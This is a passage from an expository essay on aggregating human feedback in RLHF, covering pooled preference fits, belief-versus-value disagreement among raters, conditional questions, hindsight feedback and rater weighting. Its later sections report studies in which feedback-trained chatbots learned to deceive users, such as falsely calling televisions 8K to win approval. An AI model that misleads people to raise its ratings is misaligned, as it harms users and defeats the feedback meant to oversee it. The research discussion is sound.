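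When all the raters have the same values, evidence has no such drawback. If the group gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being true, it expects making the claim to score 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, which again averages to 0.4. Its expected score would be higher if it checked first and dropped the claim if false.

### What a pooled fit recovers

So far, the developer has known each rater's scores and averaged them. In ordinary training he pools everyone's choices and fits one set of scores to them, which gives a different result. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study this difference when people fall into several types, each with its own reward function. They take the average reward as the target because choices reveal each type's scores only up to an additive constant, and only a weighted sum ranks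 responses the same way whatever those constants are.

A pooled fit can miss this target even when everyone wants accuracy. Suppose three raters care strongly about accuracy, and each scores including a claim at 10(2p − 1), where p is the probability they give the claim. Two of them give it 0.4, and the third, who has looked it up, gives it 0.99. Their scores are −2, −2 and 9.8, and the average of 1.9 favours including the claim. But the two doubters each include it in only 12% of comparisons, while the third rater almost always does, so the pooled rate is 41%. The fitted score that matches this rate is about −0.35, which favours leaving the claim out. The third rater's near-certainty has little effect because her rate of including the claim can't exceed 100%.

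Nobody could detect the mistake from anonymous data, because three raters who each gave the claim a probability of 0.482 would also include it in 41% of comparisons, and their average score really is negative. Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two responses and two types of people, nobody can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that don't record who made them. In one proof, they add people who are indifferent between all the responses and scale up everyone else's scores to keep the average the same. As the indifferent group grows, the pooled choices between any two responses approach an even split, whichever response has the higher average score.

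The pooled fit instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to another drawn from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and say that similar conclusions hold for reward models. In their example, one type of person scores short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but rank first, because they win slightly more than half of their comparisons with each alternative.

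The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. In another example, raising one response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Shirali and colleagues found the count similarly sensitive when they applied it to a survey asking 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle.

A developer who checks only how well the model fits the pooled data may miss this. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* simulates two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes. The pooled model's scores were close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the overall choice rates, but about eight times as large for the choices within each group.

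Pooling preserves the kind of agreement the bypass raters have, because both give X the same score and the fit recovers exactly 0.4. But pooling can lose agreement even when raters share the same reasons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that when the reward is a linear function of a response's features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response above another even though every rater ranks them the other way round.

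If the developer records who made each comparison, he can estimate each rater's scores and average them. This solves the anonymity problem, but the scores don't separate a rater's beliefs from their values. Raters 1 and 2 would still look like the same type of rater on X and Y, although they expect opposite results.

### Welfare computed from the raters' scores

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) measure how training methods affect people's welfare. They fit a utility function to each person's choices, then calculate how much more of that utility the person gets from a trained model than from a random choice between two responses. This measure of "impact" leaves out what happens when people follow an AI system's advice, because their formal model contains no states of the world, beliefs or predicted consequences.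 X would count as a gain for both bypass raters, although, judged by their combined values, it would leave the town worse off whatever happened to traffic.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's utilities. This is sound if the responses themselves are the outcomes, since everyone agrees on the odds of a coin flip that picks between two responses. But each person's utilities already include their beliefs about the facts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the group's ranking is based on a coherent view of those facts.

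Another result from Wojtowicz and colleagues does help explain what pooled training produces. If utilities are linear in the responses' features and users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw, the trained model gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following her choice. With the three raters above, this means including the claim 41% of the time. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, they found that some would be worse off under this kind of training than under random choice. They measured welfare by utilities fitted to people's choices, which may rest on mistaken beliefs.

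### Beliefs about the system being trained

The clearest experimental evidence that beliefs affect feedback concerns a different sort of fact, namely how capable the system will be. In a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly, and much worse if it won't. A rater who overestimates the car may prefer the cliff road, and training on her choice could cause a car that drives badly to go over the cliff.

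Their model assumes that raters judge an action by what they expect the system to do afterwards, whereas the usual assumption is that they judge it as if the system will then behave perfectly. A mistaken expectation can reduce the trained system's reward. If it makes a rater's estimate of an action's value in one situation differ by δ from the estimate that would have led to the best trained system, expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lower expected total reward by up to 10. If there are several errors, δ is the largest. The proof assumes that raters make no random mistakes and that the system learns each situation separately, so an error in one can't spread to others.

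Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They varied how often the agent made a random move and how often a simulated rater thought it would. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

| Agent's actual rate of random moves | Rater expects no random moves | Rater expects the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
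| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the agent was very erratic, a rater who expected perfect control taught it to walk close to the cliffs, where it often fell. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates, but at a rate of 0.1 the rater who wrongly expected perfect control did better.

For the human study, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated drives. All the drives were legal, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extremely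 high confidence.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drive more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

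Participants who had seen the crash also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, as rated by GPT-4, which supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs. But the video might also have made them care more about crashes, which would lower their scores for fast driving in the same way. The study didn't measure how bad participants thought a crash would be. The study shows that information about a system changes the feedback people give, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs alone were responsible.

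### Confident wording and factual errors

A response can also change what raters believe about its claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers made about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses, with separate groups judging overall quality, specific errors and tone. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

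Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. The bias shrank with cautious responses, in which the crowdworkers found more factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), though this doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers' own checks were not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023, but the direction of the bias is worrying because averaging can't remove an error that most raters share.

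*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive a response sounded and the model's internal certainty, which suggests that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy.

An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters' general impressions affect their factual judgements too. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these irrelevant responses as less factual, even though the statements in them were no less true and the instructions asked for factual accuracy in absolute terms.

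Even experts may not keep belief and value apart when they rate both. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), raters judged how severe the harm from a response would be, which is a matter of value, and separately how likely it was, which is a matter of belief. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.914. Some of that correlation may arise because the responses most likely to do harm also do the worst harm. Still, treating the likelihood ratings as independent reports of belief would be risky.

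### Whether anyone has measured spurious agreement

We can describe a rater by one belief and one utility function only if she also gives roughly the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar material, and counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this standard, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

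In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so the inconsistency was not random noise around a common average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this filtering would produce better reward models. They measured whether ratings were stable, not what raters believed, so a changed rating could mean that the rater had changed her mind about the likely harm, about how much it mattered, or about neither.

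In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to the raters' reasons. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three of these people marked three responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained each mark. A majority accepted at least two responses for 79% of the prompts, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard a response that most raters accepted.

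Chua and colleagues use a question about Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. One person answers 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another answers 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Both people could accept both dates and disagree only about what the question means, even though they seem to disagree about facts. Averaging their probabilities for "1957 is correct" would be a poor way to settle the disagreement.

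None of these studies directly measures spurious unanimity among raters, and there appears to be no published estimate of how common it is. Chua and colleagues' participants explained their marks, but nobody asked them how likely they thought the consequences were. To measure spurious unanimity directly, researchers would have to find raters who chose the same response, record each rater's probabilities and values, and check whether any shared belief would have led them all to that choice.

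The two bypass raters want opposite things and hold opposite beliefs. This combination could be more common than chance would suggest if people tend to expect what they hope for. In the crowdworker experiment, raters found more factual errors in irrelevant responses, which shows that disliking a response can affect judgements about its accuracy. That experiment did not test whether raters' wishes affect their predictions about the world in the same way.

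## Collecting factual judgements and values separately

A developer who can't separate belief from value in a comparison can ask raters about each one separately. Before writing the questions, he has to decide what the raters are for, because someone hired to check facts and someone chosen to speak for the public should answer different ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

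- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If a rater disagrees with the designers, she has made a mistake.
- *Evidence*: raters supply information that the designers lack. It may be about the world, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive.
- *Authority*: raters represent the public and have some right to settle how the system behaves, even if the designers would have decided otherwise.

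OpenAI used raters as an extension of its researchers when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in 2022. It wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Coyne points out that such a filter would make no sense for raters with authority, whose independence is the reason for asking them. Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could judge that by company policy, her own standards or the public's.

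Coyne doesn't discuss the impossibility theorems, but his roles help in choosing between the ways around them.

| Role | A suitable question | What disagreement means | Way around the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response fits our policy better? | Somebody has misread the policy | Accept a dictator, namely the designer |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | Some raters are mistaken or know less | Relax the Pareto condition and pool beliefs, or keep a range of probabilities |
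| Authority | Should the system be able to give this response? | People want different things | Honour every unanimous preference, if the raters bear the consequences |

In the first row, nobody needs to combine the raters' own beliefs and values, though the same problem arises among the designers if there are several and they disagree. In the second, a shared preference for X is only evidence of what the raters believe and want, so the developer may overrule it once he knows both. The case where raters have authority is harder to classify. Nehring distinguishes deciding for oneself from deciding for others. On that distinction, residents who will live with the bypass can insist on X. A panel that speaks for millions of strangers has a good claim to set the values, but a weaker claim to have its traffic forecasts followed.

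Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into parts and giving each part to raters in the appropriate role. He would treat whether a drug dose is correct as a matter of evidence and the chatbot's tone as a matter for the designers. One of his examples needs splitting further. He asks authority raters whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, although he accepts that there is a fact of the matter. A developer could ask evidence raters who won and authority raters whether the chatbot should say so.

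### Rating accuracy on its own

The smallest change to ordinary practice is to ask raters to score separately how accurate a response is and how good it would be if its claims were true. Some datasets already separate qualities in roughly this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rather than a person rates responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Coyne also cites experiments from 2024 in which rating aspects separately worked better than giving a single overall rating.

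The developer then has to combine the ratings, and giving accuracy a fixed weight doesn't work. Suppose two claims each have a 90% chance of being true. One gives a film's release date, and including it is worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other gives a drug dose, and including it is worth +1 if it is true and −20 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Both claims have the same accuracy rating, but only the first should be included. For each claim, the developer needs the probability that it is true, the value of including it if it is true, and the value of including it if it is false.

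For this reason a verdict of "true" often doesn't give enough information. Coyne thinks yes-or-no labels usually suffice for questions of fact, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than one rater. With three raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But the label "true" would hide the 10% risk that rules out the drug claim. The theorem doesn't apply when raters make the same mistakes, which can happen when a response sounds confident.

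Having different people give the two ratings is safer, because raters in the mental health study gave nearly the same answers for how likely a harm was and how severe it would be. Even then, accuracy ratings cover only what a response claims. If X urges the town to build the bypass and doesn't mention traffic, both raters can call it perfectly accurate while expecting opposite results from the bypass.

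### Checking the facts first

A developer can instead try to resolve the factual disagreement before the raters compare responses. He lists the claims and predictions that a choice depends on, checks them against sources or asks an expert, shows the raters what he found, and then asks which response they prefer. If the raters accept the findings, they share a probability, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and their scores for X add up to −1 again.

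This also removes the reward for recommending the bypass without mentioning a traffic study, because the raters have already read the study.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from carefully checked preference data, includes an experiment on this kind of help. The same annotators judged three similar sets of comparisons, with more assistance each time. The developers then trained a reward model on each set of judgements. The table gives the models' average scores on standard tests.

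| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a full checking protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, which could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. It is unclear how much of the larger gain came from looking up facts, because the protocol combined several kinds of help. The developers were also testing their own method, and the scores don't show whether annotators came to agree about the facts.

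The procedure gives whoever picks the sources a lot of power. If everyone accepts one expert's probability, that expert is in effect a dictator over beliefs, though not over values. That may be fine for a drug dose. But Dandekar and colleagues used a single video to change people's ratings of driving, and a slanted briefing could presumably shift ratings too.

### Asking conditional questions

The raters can also go on disagreeing about traffic if the developer takes traffic out of the question. He asks, "If the bypass made the town busier, which response would you prefer?" and then asks the same about a quieter town. The full procedure has five steps:

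1. List the states that could change somebody's preference.
2. For each state, ask every rater to compare the responses on the assumption that the state is true.
3. Measure how strong each preference is, from repeated choices or from gambles with agreed odds.
4. Ask separately how probable each state is, and pool the answers.
5. Add up the values within each state, then average the totals using the pooled probabilities.

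In the bypass case, rater 1's step 3 scores for X are +1 if the town gets busier and −2 if it gets quieter. Rater 2's are −2 and +1. The total is −1 in both states, so X loses to Y whatever probability step 4 produces. A bare vote, which ignores how strongly each rater feels, would show the developer a tie in each state, with one rater for X and one against.

The difference already appears in the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rater picks X about 60% of the time in an ordinary comparison. When the question assumes a busier town, rater 1 picks X 73% of the time and rater 2 picks it 12%, an average of about 43%. The average is the same when the question assumes a quieter town. Even a reward model fitted to these pooled choices would rank X below Y.

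Step 4 matters more when raters share values. Two raters who care equally about accuracy will both want to include a claim if it is true and leave it out if it is false, so the decision depends entirely on the pooled probability that it is true.

With conditional questions, rater 1 can also value a busier town differently in the two states. Inferring her belief from her choices required assuming that she values it the same in both.

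However, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible states, so in practice a developer could ask only about the few facts that seem likely to change a preference. Each state also leaves some things uncertain, such as whether a busier town would bring jobs, and the developer would need to ask further conditional questions to settle them.

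People may not have a ready answer to such questions either. Ghafouri and colleagues review research in which people made up their preferences on the spot, and in which they chose differently depending on whether an outcome was described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Surveys also get very different results when they add the option "I don't know". A developer can reword and repeat some conditional questions, and give less weight to answers that change. This won't catch raters who consistently understand a question differently from each other. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

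### Feedback after the outcome

Raters who gave feedback after learning the consequences would not have to predict them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three models. The chatbot can see each model's features, but the customer has to ask about them. With ordinary feedback, she rates the conversation as soon as it ends. With hindsight feedback, she rates it after deciding whether to buy and finding out whether the product does what she needed.

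A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It also chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues trained smaller Llama models on one kind of feedback or the other. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, and no purchase as 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with a lower score if the customer could have bought a cheaper suitable one. With ordinary feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while this measure of benefit fell below zero. One chatbot recommended two of three televisions as 8K, though none of them was.

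They then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half of the participants assigned to each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

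Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so you couldn't tell from these ratings which one was misleading them. Training on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. The average score on a set of hallucination tests was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after ordinary feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that training on ordinary feedback can make a model more deceptive. When the model had no information about a feature, the share of cases in which it made deceptive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after this training. When it knew that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

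Liang and colleagues attribute their result to whose prediction determines the score. With immediate feedback, the score depends on the customer's prediction, so the chatbot can raise it by making her too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, the score depends on the simulator's prediction, whatever the chatbot tells the customer. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. But a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well.

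A simulated outcome is much like a conditional question in which the simulator sets the condition. The raters' average scores for X add up to −1 however often the simulator's runs make the town busier. That frequency replaces both raters' beliefs about traffic, so their disagreement about it no longer affects the result.

The experiment tested only the factual half of the problem. The researchers gave participants their requirements, so nobody disagreed about what a good purchase was. A language model, not people, made the training comparisons, and the trained models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Ratings based on real outcomes would also depend partly on luck. Customers who took a reckless investment tip and made money will praise it, so a developer needs many outcomes before the average rating is a useful measure of the advice.

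### Weighting raters by track record

When raters disagree about a fact and nobody can look it up, their past accuracy may show whom to trust. The developer asks them for probabilities on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then scores each response, for example by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Raters with better scores get more weight in the pooled belief, while everyone's values keep the same weights as before.

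If rater 1 gets three times rater 2's weight on factual questions because of her forecasting record, linear pooling gives T a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. X is still worth −1, because her preferences count no more than before. Desai and colleagues' agent, by contrast, gives more weight to the better forecaster's preferences.

The meaning of the weights depends on the choice of test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking raters on comparisons whose answers are easy to predict, chosen from pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident. This can expose careless raters, but it is a poor test of factual knowledge because a preference between two responses also reflects values, and a rater with unusual values would fail it. OpenAI's 75% cut-off has the same weakness if the raters are supposed to supply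 evidence. A fair test would use questions whose true answers don't depend on what anyone wants.

It takes many questions to tell good raters from lucky ones. Someone who is right 80% of the time will often score between 67% and 93% on ten questions, since the standard error is about 13 percentage points. With a hundred questions, the standard error falls to 4 points. A rater's record also measures accuracy only on the subject of the questions. A developer can weight raters differently for traffic and for trade, but the pooled probabilities may then contradict each other when the questions are logically connected.

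### When the procedure overrules everyone

All of these procedures have a flaw that better questions can't remove, except the first part of Coyne's scheme, where the designer decides. By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, a procedure that combines beliefs and values separately and lets no single rater dictate its beliefs must sometimes choose an option that every rater expects to be worse than another available option. In the bypass case, it chooses Y although both raters preferred X.

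The raters could reasonably object, since they answered every question honestly and the developer used their answers to justify something neither of them wants. The pooled probability of 0.5 is also neither rater's opinion. The objection is strongest in matters that concern only one person. If a woman asks a chatbot about a risk to her own savings, she may not want it to weigh the forecasts of people who will lose nothing. If users find that the system keeps rejecting choices they all support, some will switch to a different system.

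The developer can reply that he asked the raters for help in advising other people, and that an ordinary comparison leaves out part of what they told him. It shows that both like X, but not that at least one of them would oppose X whatever view of traffic they shared. This reply seems good when the raters are there to supply evidence. A doctor who checks drug doses, for example, has no personal claim to see her favourite response win. The reply is much weaker when the raters are residents deciding about their own town.

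With separate answers, a developer can also choose whether to give X its ex ante score of 0.8 or test whether any shared belief would support that score. Ordinary comparisons of X and Y give him only the 0.8. He can also list the cases in which his procedure overrules all the raters and have someone review them. Z, the bypass with a park, would not be on the list. The list would also help show how often raters agree for conflicting reasons.

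### Disputed facts and wishful beliefs

Pooling is least convincing when experts disagree. If half of the traffic engineers give T a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.2, the developer can still reject X, but he must choose a probability or a level of caution to settle a claim whose estimates span the same range. The chatbot can instead describe the dispute. Raters can judge whether that description is accurate even though they can't agree on the claim.

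The choice of experts can also let values influence the probabilities. Suppose people who want a busier town tend to expect one. If nine such people give T a probability of 0.8 and one opponent gives it 0.2, the average is 0.74. The nine people's values then affect the result twice, once directly and once through their forecasts. A developer can reduce this by asking about traffic before showing the responses, or by asking engineers who live elsewhere.

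Coyne notes, however, that people in the affected group are sometimes the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. Excluding everyone with a stake in such a decision would also exclude the best evidence about it, so he would recruit raters with a wide range of experience.

### Raters who misreport their beliefs

Raters who know how the developer will use their probabilities may have a reason to lie about them. The bypass raters have no such reason, because X loses at every probability. Suppose instead that a response recommends a street market. If the market draws a crowd, rater 1 gains 3 and rater 2 loses 1. If nobody comes, rater 1 loses 1 and rater 2 is unaffected. Both raters think the probability of a crowd is 0.4, so the total expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, and the procedure favours the market.

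Rater 2 expects to lose 0.4 from this. If he instead reports a probability of 0.26, which wouldn't look suspicious, the average falls to 0.33, the total becomes −0.01 and the market loses.

The usual remedy is to penalise inaccuracy. If rater 2's penalty is proportional to his squared error, he minimises the expected penalty by reporting what he believes. But shading his answer from 0.4 to 0.26 adds only 0.14², or about 0.02, to his expected squared error. For honesty to be his better option, the penalty for a full point of squared error would have to be worth more than 20 of his utility units. And if his lie stops the market, nobody will learn whether a crowd would have come, so his error can't be scored. To keep him honest, the town would have to hold some of the markets that the procedure rejects, chosen at random.

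Weighting raters by their track records helps in the same limited way. A rater who distorts many answers will lose influence, provided the outcomes become known. But a patient rater can build up a good record by answering honestly on questions he doesn't care about, then use the added weight to distort the result on the one he does.

These worries are smaller for raters with nothing to gain, such as paid strangers who will never visit the town. Each rater in a large panel also has little power to move the average, though many raters could still move it if they skewed their answers in the same direction. The developer can also take probabilities from one group and values from another, so that nobody supplies both. People can still exaggerate how much they care, and scoring their forecasts doesn't prevent this.

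### Outcomes too distant to observe

A buyer can learn a television's resolution within a day, but a town may need ten years to learn what a bypass did to its trade. By then, the developer will have replaced the chatbot many times. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A simulator that projects the town ten years ahead relies on its own traffic forecast, which no one can yet check against the outcome.

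Developers could use earlier signs, such as traffic counts in the first month, which can arrive in time to score forecasters and inform raters. But someone still has to judge what a busy first month implies about the tenth year, and raters can disagree about that as much as they did about the bypass. A record of good one-month forecasts is only weak evidence of skill at ten-year ones. For such questions, conditional answers may be the most useful to collect. Raters can say today what they would want in either future, and the developer can revise the probabilities as evidence arrives without asking them again.
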